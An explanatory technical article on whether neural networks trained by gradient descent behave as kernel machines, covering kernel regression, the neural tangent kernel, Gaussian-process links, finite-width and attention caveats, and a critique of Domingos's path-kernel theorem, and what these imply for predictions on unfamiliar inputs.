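# Neural networks as kernel machines, and what that implies for their reliability on unfamiliar inputs

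## What are kernel machines and interpolators, and why compare neural networks with them?

A kernel machine makes predictions by comparing a new input with its stored training examples. It scores how similar the input is to each example, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. Researchers have used such models since the 1960s. One type, the support vector machine, was the leading method until deep neural networks overtook it around 2012, according to Quanta Magazine's *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery*. A neural network looks quite different. It passes an input through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. Once trained, the network no longer needs the training examples.

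A neural network of infinite width, set up in a particular way, trains exactly as a kernel machine does. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, extended a version of this claim to all models trained by gradient descent. A kernel machine predicts by weighing stored examples. Whether networks must therefore fail on inputs unlike those examples depends on what a kernel machine can do, and the definition permits a great deal. Mitra (2021), in *Fitting Elephants*, came close to concluding that they must. He wrote that learners which fit their data exactly will not in general extrapolate, and connected this with the trouble deep networks have where training data is sparse.

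### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, each example pairs an input $x_i$, such as a photograph, with a correct label $y_i$, such as "cat". A model is a function $f(x, \theta)$ of an input $x$ and a list of adjustable numbers $\theta$, called parameters. A loss function measures the error of a single prediction, for instance as the squared difference between output and label. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training pairs, $L(\theta)$, small. The real goal is generalisation, which means small loss on pairs not used in training.

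Gradient descent is the standard way to train. The gradient $\nabla L$ records how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so the method repeatedly takes a step in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_k = \theta_{k-1} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{k-1})$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. As $\eta$ shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a smooth path called gradient flow, which obeys $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$. Theorists prefer gradient flow because calculus applies to it directly, though practitioners use finite steps, each computed on a small random batch of the data.

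Suppose we fit a model with one parameter, $f(x) = wx$, to two training pairs, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The average squared loss is $(w-1)^2/2$ and its gradient is $w - 1$. Starting from $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves $w$ to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, approaching 1. Gradient flow follows the curve $w(t) = 1 - e^{-t}$, which also approaches 1.

### Kernels and kernel machines

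A kernel is a function $K(x, x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. It must be symmetric and positive semi-definite, which means that for any inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any real numbers $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the sum of $c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j)$ over all $i$ and $j$ is never negative. These conditions guarantee that the kernel equals a dot product, $K(x, x') = \varphi(x) \cdot \varphi(x')$, for some function $\varphi$, called a feature map, that turns each input into a vector.

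Quanta Magazine illustrates the idea with cats and dogs plotted by snout size and ear size. If no straight line separates the two species, we can add a third coordinate, snout size times ear size, and look for a plane that does. The feature map here sends $(s, e)$ to $(s, e, se)$. Some feature maps produce vectors with infinitely many coordinates, but the kernel still gives their dot product by a short formula. Computing the dot product without constructing the vectors is called the kernel trick.

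A kernel machine has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K(x, x_i) + b$$

with one weight $\alpha_i$ per training example and a constant $b$, which is zero in everything below. Since every kernel value is a dot product, the same function can also be written $f(x) = w \cdot \varphi(x)$, where $w$ is the weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors. So a kernel machine is a tally of similarities to stored examples, and it is equally a linear rule in feature space. The first description makes it sound like a device for looking things up nearby. The second carries no such suggestion, because a linear rule extends as far as its features do.

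To find the weights, one can require the model to match every training label exactly. Many functions usually manage this, and kernel regression without regularisation (that is, without any penalty that trades away fit for smoothness) selects the one whose vector $w$ is shortest. Its formula is

$$f(x) = K(x, X)\, K(X, X)^{-1}\, Y$$

where $X$ stands for the training inputs, $Y$ for their labels, $K(X, X)$ for the table of similarities among training inputs, and $K(x, X)$ for the row of similarities between the new input and each of them. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, point out that gradient descent started from zero arrives at this same minimum-norm function. The formula needs a table that has an inverse, a condition that Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, in *Mind the spikes*, state explicitly. Where the inverse does not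 exist, the shortest-$w$ rule still picks out a function, provided that some function fits the data at all.

### Two points, two kernels

The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are enough to show how much hangs on the choice of kernel. Start with the Gaussian kernel $K(x, x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls off quickly with distance. The similarity between the two training inputs is $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$, so the table has ones on its diagonal and 0.607 elsewhere, and its determinant is $1 - 0.607^2 \approx 0.632$. Inverting it and multiplying by the labels gives weights of $-0.607/0.632 \approx -0.96$ for the first point and $1/0.632 \approx 1.58$ for the second:

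$$f(x) = -0.96\, e^{-x^2/2} + 1.58\, e^{-(x-1)^2/2}$$

The negative weight cancels the second point's influence at $x = 0$, where the label is zero. Halfway between the points, both similarities are about 0.88 and the prediction is 0.55. At $x = 5$, the similarities are only 0.000004 and 0.0003, and the prediction is about 0.0005. Any input far enough from both points gets a prediction of almost zero, whatever the labels were.

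Now take the linear kernel $K(x, x') = xx'$. Its table has no inverse, because the input 0 has zero similarity to everything, but the minimum-norm function is still $f(x) = x$, which predicts 5 at $x = 5$. (The kernel $1 + xx'$ has an invertible table. Its weights are $-1$ and 1, and they give the same line.)

| Kernel | $x = 0$ | $x = 0.5$ | $x = 1$ | $x = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, width 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.0005 |
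| Gaussian, width 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 5 |

The middle row uses $e^{-(x-x')^2/200}$, the same bell curve stretched tenfold. Its predictions follow the straight line quite closely up to $x = 5$, but they too fall to nearly zero by $x = 50$. All three models are kernel machines, and all three fit the data perfectly. The two training pairs give no reason to prefer one model over another, and which one is right at $x = 5$ depends on the process that produced the data.

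### Three meanings of "interpolate"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the verb "interpolate", which has three meanings. In recent learning theory, including Belkin's *Fit without fear* (2021), it means to fit the training labels exactly, noise included, and an interpolator is any model that does this. In geometry, a prediction counts as interpolation if the new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. In the two-point example, the hull is the interval from 0 to 1. In everyday scientific use, interpolating means estimating a value from known examples close by.

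These properties can easily occur separately. The linear model at $x = 5$ is an interpolator in the exact-fit sense, but the input lies well outside the hull, and the prediction is five times larger than any label in the data, which no averaging of neighbours could produce. A model that averages the labels of the ten nearest examples predicts from nearby points but generally misses the individual labels. The algorithm Mitra discusses does both. It averages over neighbours with weights that grow without limit as the new input approaches a training point, so it passes through every label, and beyond the last data point its output levels off to a constant. Mitra is right that this algorithm cannot extrapolate, but that is because it averages locally, and exact fitting alone would not prevent extrapolation.

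Whether a new input is "nearby" or "inside" the training data also depends on the space in which we measure it. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) stress that the similarity relevant to a trained network depends on how its parameters affect its outputs, so two inputs far apart in raw distance can count as close, and vice versa. The choice of space matters for the hull too. With high-dimensional inputs such as images, new test points almost always fall outside the hull of the raw training data, even when both come from the same source.

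The word "unfamiliar" is also ambiguous. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. For a classifier of cats and dogs, OOD inputs include both a slightly blurred photograph of a cat, which closely resembles the training data, and a chest X-ray. In the two-point example, they include both test inputs that cluster near 1 and an input of 5. A model may handle the mild shift but be useless on the distant input, so its performance on one is weak evidence of its performance on the other.

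### Random labels and the case for comparison

Interest in kernel machines revived because of a puzzle about in-distribution data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, then retrained them with every label replaced by a random one. A version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy both times. With the true labels, and without data augmentation or weight decay, it scored 85.75% on test images. With random labels it scored 9.78%, about the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, a network fit 95.2% of about a million random training labels across 1,000 categories.

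Classical theory explains good generalisation by limits on what a model could have fitted. If a model can match only a few patterns of labels, its success on the training data is evidence that it will predict well on new data. This argument gives no guarantee for a network that can match any labels. Zhang and colleagues could not attribute the networks' good predictions to limits imposed by regularisation either, because the networks predicted well without it.

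Two years later Belkin and colleagues showed that this does not require a deep network. Across six real datasets, kernel machines that fitted their training data exactly or nearly so performed at or close to their best on test data. On handwritten digits, they stayed well above chance even with 80% of the labels corrupted. A Gaussian kernel needed 20 passes through the digit data to fit the true labels and 873 to fit random ones. A Laplacian kernel, which is similar but has a sharp peak, needed 4 and 7. Yet the two kernels did about equally well on test data, so how easily a model fits noise seems to be a poor guide to how well it predicts.

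This gave theorists a practical reason to study kernel machines, whose solutions they can write down and analyse. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) goes further and argues that none of this pattern is specific to networks. He reproduces the noisy-label results with a Gaussian process, a probabilistic relative of kernel regression, and attributes them to combining a flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions. But similar behaviour doesn't show that networks and kernel machines work the same way. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training example also fits its training data exactly and predicts reasonably well, but this doesn't make networks nearest-neighbour rules. Wilson himself lists representation learning among the features that distinguish networks.

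### How an exact fit can predict well, and for which inputs

An interpolator trained on noisy labels must be wrong at the mislabeled points, but it can still be right almost everywhere else. In an example from Belkin, the training points are the $d + 1$ corners of a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three). The correct label is 1 throughout the simplex, but one corner is mislabeled $-1$. A classifier that uses the sign of the linear function passing through all the corner labels is wrong only in a smaller simplex around the bad corner. This region takes up $1/2^d$ of the total volume, which is a quarter in two dimensions and less than a thousandth in ten.

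Haas and colleagues prove that when the input dimension is fixed, minimum-norm fits of noisy data with many common kernels keep a substantial error no matter how much data is added. They fix this by adding a very narrow spike to the kernel, which absorbs the noise at each training point and leaves the function smooth elsewhere. There is still no general explanation of why some interpolators predict well despite fitting noise, according to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026). Many accounts credit a preference for simple functions among those that fit the data. Classical theorems link the simplicity of a whole class of functions to good prediction, but Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn know of no theorem that does the same for the simplicity of an individual function.

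Whatever the explanation, this success is on ID inputs. These theorems and test scores concern the average loss over the training distribution, which doesn't depend on a model's output where that distribution has zero probability. Suppose that inputs in the two-point example always fall between 0 and 1. The width-1 Gaussian model and the straight line never differ by more than 0.07 in that range, so they would get similar test scores, but at $x = 5$ they differ by 5.

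Theory can predict some effects of milder shifts, and not all of them are reassuring. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies linear models whose inputs vary a lot in a few directions and very little in a great many others. The noise these models fit is spread across the low-variance directions, so it barely affects predictions on ordinary test inputs. If new inputs vary no more in those directions than the old ones did, the error stays comparable to the ID error. If they vary much more, the noise can noticeably affect the predictions. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) tested linear interpolators on altered photographs and found that blurring the images could bring the error below its ID level, while adding pixel noise raised it.

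## When is a very wide network exactly a kernel machine?

In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that as the layers of a network widen, training it by gradient descent turns into kernel regression with a fixed kernel, which they named the neural tangent kernel (NTK). In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019), Lee, Xiao and colleagues showed that a wide enough network behaves throughout training like a linear function of its parameters. The shortest derivation of the kernel result starts from this linear behavior.

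### Linearising the network and solving for its output

Take a network $f(x, \theta)$ with a single output, and write $\theta_0$ for its parameters and $f_0(x)$ for its output before training. For parameters close to $\theta_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x, \theta) \approx f_0(x) + \nabla f_0(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

The gradient here is with respect to the parameters. The right-hand side is linear in $\theta$, but it can be a very complicated function of $x$, because $\nabla f_0(x)$ usually is. So the linearised network is a linear rule in a feature space, with feature map $\nabla f_0(x)$ and kernel

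$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla f_0(x) \cdot \nabla f_0(x')$$

This is the tangent kernel at the start of training. Two inputs count as similar if a small parameter change that raises the output at one also raises it at the other. For the one-parameter model $f(x) = wx$, the gradient is $x$, so the tangent kernel is the linear kernel $xx'$.

Now train the linearised network by gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors. The parameters move according to

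$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f_0(x_i)\,\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $\nabla f_0(x)$ gives the rate at which the output changes at any input $x$:

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Theta(x, x_i)\,\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)$$

Each training error pushes on the output at $x$ in proportion to the similarity between $x$ and that training input. At the training inputs themselves, the errors $r = f(X) - Y$ obey $dr/dt = -\Theta(X,X)\,r$, so $r(t) = e^{-\Theta(X,X)t}\,(f_0(X) - Y)$. The error along each eigenvector of the similarity table decays at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. Substituting this into the equation for a new input and integrating up to time $t$ gives

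$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\Theta(X,X)t}\right)\big(Y - f_0(X)\big)$$

and as training continues the exponential vanishes, leaving

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\big(Y - f_0(X)\big)$$

The last bracket holds the initial outputs at the training inputs, since those are what training has to correct. (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, print the initial output at the new input there instead. The slip disappears once they average over random starts, because both quantities average to zero.)

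The trained network equals its random starting function $f_0$ plus a kernel regression on the errors of $f_0$. Strictly speaking, this is a kernel machine only if $f_0$ is constant, which an ordinary random start doesn't guarantee. One remedy is to create the hidden neurons in identical pairs with output weights of $+1$ and $-1$, so that the network outputs zero everywhere before training. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) uses this method.

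### Why the kernel stays fixed in a wide network

The solution is exact for the linearised model. In a real network the gradients change as the parameters move, and the tangent kernel changes with them. To see why width prevents this, consider a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation, a fixed nonlinear function, and all the weights start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The derivative of the output with respect to any one weight has a factor of $1/\sqrt{m}$, so each weight moves by only about $1/\sqrt{m}$ during training. That movement changes the output by about $1/\sqrt{m}$ times $1/\sqrt{m}$, or $1/m$. The effects of the $m$ neurons add up in a common direction, so the total change in the output doesn't shrink with width. With 10,000 neurons, weights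 that start at a typical size of 1 move by roughly 0.01, which is still enough to fit the labels.

The tangent kernel of this network is an average over neurons:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[\sigma(w_j \cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x') + a_j^2\,\sigma'(w_j \cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_j \cdot x')\; x \cdot x'\Big]$$

By the law of large numbers, this average approaches the same value for any random initialisation, and it barely changes when every weight shifts by 0.01. Lee and colleagues proved that, for networks of any fixed depth, the change in the kernel and the gap between the network and its linearisation both shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{m}$.

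This argument appears circular. The kernel stays put because the weights move little, the weights move little because the errors decay quickly, and the errors decay quickly because the kernel stays put. Zhu resolves this by considering the first moment at which the weights could have moved too far and showing that the errors decay too fast for that to happen. A computer has checked the proof line by line in the proof language Lean.

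### What the theorem assumes

| Condition | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Factor of $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ in each layer, independent Gaussian starting weights | Each weight moves little, but together they change the output |
| Width goes to infinity while dataset and depth stay fixed | The kernel is the same for every random start and constant in training |
| Smooth activation with bounded slope | Small weight changes cause small kernel changes |
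| Gradient flow, or full-batch steps with learning rate below $2/(\lambda_{\min} + \lambda_{\max})$ | Finite steps converge and stay close to the linearised path |
| Smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ of $\Theta(X,X)$ above zero | The inverse exists and every training error decays |
| Squared loss | The equation for the outputs has a closed-form solution |
| Training to convergence | The exponential term vanishes |

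Several of these conditions can be relaxed. With other losses, a wide network still linearises, but its outputs have to be solved for numerically. Jacot and colleagues proved that the eigenvalue condition holds for distinct inputs on the unit sphere whenever the activation is not a polynomial. The ReLU activation, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, fails the smoothness condition because it has a kink at zero, but a separate theorem by Arora and colleagues covers it. Lee and colleagues stated their result for inputs of length at most 1, and Ziomek and colleagues argue that it also holds for longer ones.

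The scaling matters more. Lee and colleagues get the same limit without the explicit factors by shrinking the learning rate as width grows. But under some other scalings, even an infinitely wide network keeps changing its features during training, which a fixed kernel cannot reproduce.

The results above don't specify how wide a network must be, but Zhu's theorem gives explicit widths for networks with one hidden layer and the smooth tanh activation. For 16 training points in 8 dimensions, it guarantees the result with 99% probability if the network has at least $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ neurons. For 32 points in 16 dimensions, the sufficient width is at least $10^{16}$. Much smaller widths may well be enough, but no one will build a network wide enough for the guarantee to apply.

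### The kernel of a two-layer ReLU network

For the network above with ReLU activation, the infinite-width average has a closed form. If $\phi$ is the angle between $x$ and $x'$, then

$$\Theta(x,x') = \frac{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}{2\pi}\Big[\sin\phi + 2(\pi - \phi)\cos\phi\Big]$$

The online tutorial *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* gives an equivalent kernel that is twice as large because of a different scaling. The factor of two cancels in $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$, so the average prediction is the same.

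We can apply this kernel to the training pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) from the previous section. To give each neuron an adjustable offset, add a second coordinate that always equals 1, so that the inputs 0 and 1 become the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their lengths are 1 and $\sqrt{2}$ and the angle between them is 45 degrees, or $\pi/4$, so

$$\Theta(0,1) = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2\pi}\left[\sin\frac{\pi}{4} + \frac{3\pi}{2}\cos\frac{\pi}{4}\right] = \frac{1 + 3\pi/2}{2\pi} \approx 0.909$$

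Each input's similarity to itself is half of $2\|x\|^2$, which gives 1 and 2. Inverting the table gives weights of about $-0.77$ and $0.85$. Starting from zero output, the infinitely wide network predicts 0.49 at $x = 0.5$ and 3.65 at $x = 5$. Like the linear kernel, and unlike the width-1 Gaussian, its prediction at 5 is well above every training label. How NTK predictors behave even farther from the training data depends on the architecture.

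### The link to Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Its covariance function is a kernel. Before training, the output of a very wide network is a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem the network is a draw from a Gaussian process with covariance $K$. For the two-layer network, $K$ is the part of $\Theta$ that comes from the output weights $a_j$.

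The trained network's output is linear in $f_0$, so the trained networks also form a Gaussian process. Their average over random starts is $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$, because $f_0$ averages to zero. This is also the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with covariance $\Theta$, which is the average we would get if we drew random functions from that process and kept only those that pass through the training labels.

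Their spread would be different, however. The posterior variance is

$$\Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x)$$

while the variance among trained networks, with $\beta = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$, is

$$K(x,x) - 2\beta K(X,x) + \beta K(X,X)\beta^{T}$$

The networks' initial outputs have covariance $K$, and gradient descent corrects them using $\Theta$. Lee and colleagues note that training all the layers does not in general sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model. In the two-point example, the trained networks have a standard deviation of 1.54 at $x = 5$, against 2.92 for the Gaussian process with covariance $\Theta$. If we train only the output weights, the two kernels coincide and the trained networks follow the posterior of the Gaussian process with covariance $K$. In the example, this posterior has a mean of 4.48 and a standard deviation of 1.43 at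 $x = 5$.

### How closely finite networks follow the limit

The original experiments agreed well with the theory at widths far below Zhu's. Jacot and colleagues trained ten networks of width 50 and ten of width 1,000 on four points of a circle. At both widths, the mean and spread of the resulting functions were close to predictions. The kernel itself, however, grew noticeably over 200 training steps at width 500, though it hardly changed at width 10,000.

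When Lee and colleagues trained networks on 128 handwritten digits, the relative change in the kernel fell almost in proportion to $1/m$, faster than the theorem guarantees. They also trained a wide residual network, a type of image classifier, with 1,024 channels in each layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Its loss and accuracy curves closely followed those of its linearised version. But they chose learning rates small enough for the theory to apply, and in their tests the mismatch between networks and their linearised versions grew with the size of the dataset. They cautioned that some layers of modern networks may operate far from the linear regime.

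A finite network also starts training with a slightly different tangent kernel from the infinite-width one. Lee and colleagues found that a network's own initial kernel predicted its behaviour better than the infinite-width kernel did. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) calculates corrections to the infinite-width limit for fully connected networks, mostly to order $1/m$.

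Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*. They generated 1,000 data points from an NTK and compared kernel regression with networks of width 10,000. With one hidden layer, the network's error was 0.207 and the matching kernel's was 0.063. Adding a layer cut the network's error by about 7%, but the corresponding kernels' error changed by less than 0.1% in two versions and rose by 3% in another. This evidence against the theorem is weaker than it looks, because the networks trained for a fixed number of passes through the data and the paper doesn't show that they had converged, which the theorem requires. A single network may also retain part of its random starting function, which the kernel regression leaves out.

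Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of using the kernel as a stand-in for a network trained in the ordinary way. Qadeer, Engel and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression*, also found that kernels computed from finite networks were more accurate on test data than the networks themselves.

### Depth

The theorem holds depth fixed while width grows, but real networks can be deep relative to their width. If the ratio of depth to width is large, the tangent kernel varies so much between random initializations that no single limiting kernel describes it (reviewed in St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, 2025).

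If width goes to infinity first and depth afterwards, the kernel converges, but its limit assigns about the same similarity to every pair of different inputs, so the prediction at a new input no longer depends informatively on the data. St-Arnaud and colleagues show that ReLU networks avoid this collapse if depth and training time grow at suitable rates with the dataset. According to *Depth-induced NTK* (2025), earlier attempts to apply the width-based kernel to deep networks either performed noticeably worse or needed unnatural starting weights.

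St-Arnaud and colleagues also question how "lazy" wide networks are. Individual hidden neurons barely change in their experiments, but the combined change across the last hidden layer does not vanish as width grows.

### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, use an operation called attention. It scores the similarity of each pair of tokens (roughly, words) with a dot product and mixes the tokens' vectors according to the scores. Several copies of this operation, called heads, run in parallel.

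Earlier work obtained a Gaussian limit for attention either by letting the number of heads go to infinity or by scaling the attention scores down so that they approached zero. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, kept the usual scaling and a finite number of heads. The scores then become Gaussian, as *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) also finds in its infinite-width limit. But they stay random however wide the layer is, so the output is Gaussian only given the scores. This result undermines the Gaussian-process description of an untrained attention layer, but it doesn't show how such a layer behaves in training.

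Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) address the tangent kernel more directly in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*. A two-layer ReLU network approached its kernel limit as they increased its width. When they placed a simplified attention step in front of the network, increasing the width made its distance from the limit go up and down on handwritten digits and keep rising on CIFAR-10.

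They attribute this to the attention step, which cubes the condition number of the data's similarity table (the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero eigenvalue). The width they derive grows with the sixth power of that number and exceeds $10^{24}$ for the digits and $10^{29}$ for CIFAR-10. I would not apply these figures to language models, because the simplified attention has no trainable parameters and mixes whole training examples, whereas a transformer mixes the tokens within one input. The derivation also relies on an upper bound on the kernel's random error, and such bounds usually show which widths are sufficient, not which are necessary.

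### When the kernel is nearly linear

Even where a network matches its kernel, the kernel may predict no differently from a linear model. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where the number of training examples and the input dimension $d$ grow in proportion. It assumes that the inputs are linear transformations of vectors with independent coordinates, so that the data spread out in every direction. In this setting, a large class of kernels, including the NTK of fully connected networks, makes the same predictions as a suitably regularised linear regression.

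The reason is that independent high-dimensional vectors are almost orthogonal. After rescaling to unit length, their dot product $u$ is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$ if all directions are equally likely. The two-layer ReLU kernel for unit vectors with a small dot product is approximately

$$\Theta \approx 0.159 + 0.5u + 0.24u^2$$

With 10,000 dimensions, the similarity $u$ between two different inputs is about 0.01, so the linear term is about 0.005 and the quadratic term about 0.00002. The kernel is still curved, but $u$ is rarely large enough for the curvature to matter. Each input's similarity to itself is much larger, which acts like a regularisation penalty. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues show that the match with a linear model holds at every step of gradient descent. If the labels come from a Gaussian process with such a kernel, a linear model achieves the lowest possible error, however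 nonlinear the true function is.

They take this as a caution about the data model theorists often use, which assumes independent coordinates, because real data such as images have much more structure. The equivalence also applies only to random test inputs from the training distribution. On other inputs, the predictions of the kernel and the linear model can still differ.

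## Is every network trained by gradient descent a kernel machine?

The equivalence between wide networks and kernel machines depends on a tangent kernel that stays fixed during training. Domingos's theorem drops this condition and covers any model trained by gradient flow, whatever its width or architecture, as long as the model's output is a differentiable function of its parameters. But the kernel then changes during training, and it is debatable whether the result is still a kernel machine.

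### The theorem and its proof

Write $f_t(x)$ for the model's output at time $t$ of a training run that ends at time $T$. The path kernel adds up the tangent kernel over the whole run:

$$\Theta_t(x,x') = \nabla f_t(x)\cdot\nabla f_t(x') \qquad\qquad P(x,x') = \int_0^T \Theta_t(x,x')\,dt$$

The proof uses the chain rule twice. Let the total loss be the sum of the losses on the training examples, and let $\ell_i'(t)$ be the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the model's output there. (For half the squared error, this is just the error $f_t(x_i) - y_i$.) Under gradient flow, the output at any input $x$ changes at the rate

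$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt} = \nabla f_t(x)\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla f_t(x)\cdot\nabla L(\theta)$$

The loss depends on the parameters only through the outputs at the training inputs. Applying the chain rule to the loss therefore gives

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i'(t)\,\nabla f_t(x_i)$$

Substituting this into the previous line produces dot products of gradients, which are tangent kernel values:

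$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i'(t)\,\Theta_t(x,x_i)$$

This is the equation of the linearised network from the previous section, except that the kernel now varies with time. Integrating from 0 to $T$ gives

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\int_0^T \ell_i'(t)\,\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,dt$$

To make this look like a kernel machine, Domingos multiplies and divides each term by the path kernel:

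$$f_T(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,P(x,x_i), \qquad a_i = -\frac{\int_0^T \ell_i'(t)\,\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,dt}{P(x,x_i)}, \qquad b = f_0(x)$$

He describes $a_i$ as an average of $-\ell_i'$ over the training run, weighted by the tangent kernel. If the tangent kernel never changes, as in the infinite-width case, it cancels from the fraction and $a_i$ is a plain average over time, the same for every query.

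### What Domingos concluded

The same algebra applies to the parameters. Integrating their equation of motion shows that the trained weights equal the starting weights plus a sum of gradients taken at the training examples, each multiplied by $-\ell_i'$. Domingos calls this a superposition of the training examples. Running the network on a query then amounts to comparing it with every example at once, without storing any of them. This conclusion is sound, though each example's gradient changes during training, so no single fixed vector represents that example in the sum.

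He also concluded that the theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations of their data. He argued that they rely on predefined features, as other kernel machines do, because the features are gradients of a predefined function and gradient descent only selects among them. But the architecture fixes only the form of that function. Its gradients depend on the current parameters, which the training data have shaped, so the features at the end of training can be quite different from those at the start.

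The performance of deep networks can fall off rapidly as a query moves away from the nearest training example, and Domingos writes that this is what one would expect of kernel estimators in high-dimensional spaces. But he also points out that inputs far apart in ordinary distance can be close in gradient space, such as the peaks of a sine wave. For the model $a\sin(bx)$ the gradient is $(\sin bx,\; ax\cos bx)$, which equals $(1, 0)$ at every peak when $a$ is positive, so a kernel that compares these gradients treats all the peaks as the same input.

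### Weights that depend on the query

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) uses the usual definition of a kernel machine, in which the weights do not depend on the query and $b$ is a constant. The formula in Domingos's theorem does not meet this definition. Domingos acknowledges this in a remark, but adds that the $a_i$ still play a role similar to ordinary example weights.

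A model with one parameter shows how loose the similarity can be. Let $f(x) = wx + w^2x^2$, trained from $w = 0$ on the single pair (1, 2) with half the squared error as the loss. The output at 1 is $w + w^2$, so training moves $w$ from 0 towards 1. The gradient at an input $x$ is $x + 2wx^2$, which rises from 1 to 3 at $x = 1$ and from $-1$ to 1 at $x = -1$. The tangent kernel between the training input and the query $-1$ therefore starts negative and ends positive.

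When $w$ reaches about 0.82, the negative and positive parts cancel and the path kernel between $-1$ and 1 is exactly zero. By then the output at $-1$ has moved from 0 to about $-0.15$, which no finite weight multiplied by zero can produce. The last step of the proof therefore fails here, although the integral before it is still correct. Later, at $w = 0.99$, the training example has a weight of 0.47 for the query 1 and $-0.01$ for the query $-1$. Since $-\ell_1'$ was positive throughout the run, the weight of $-0.01$ cannot be an average of it in any ordinary sense.

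A separate difficulty is that the path kernel depends on the route the parameters took, so nobody can compute it without training the network first, whereas ordinary kernel regression starts from a chosen kernel. If the kernel can depend on the trained network, almost any function can be written as a kernel machine. Given any finished function $f$ that is not zero at a training input $x_1$, define $K(x,x') = f(x)f(x')$. This is a valid kernel, and $f(x) = K(x,x_1)/f(x_1)$ is a kernel machine with one example. The path kernel is far more informative than this example because it comes from the training process. Still, the theorem describes a finished run exactly but does not identify a kernel machine that someone could have chosen in advance.

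Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the dependence of $a_i$ on the query hard to interpret and prefer to stop at the integral. They point out that the time derivative of the output is exactly a kernel machine. At each moment its kernel is the current tangent kernel and its weights are $-\ell_i'(t)$, which do not depend on $x$ or its distance from the data. The trained network is the initial function plus the integral of these machines over training time, each with its own kernel.

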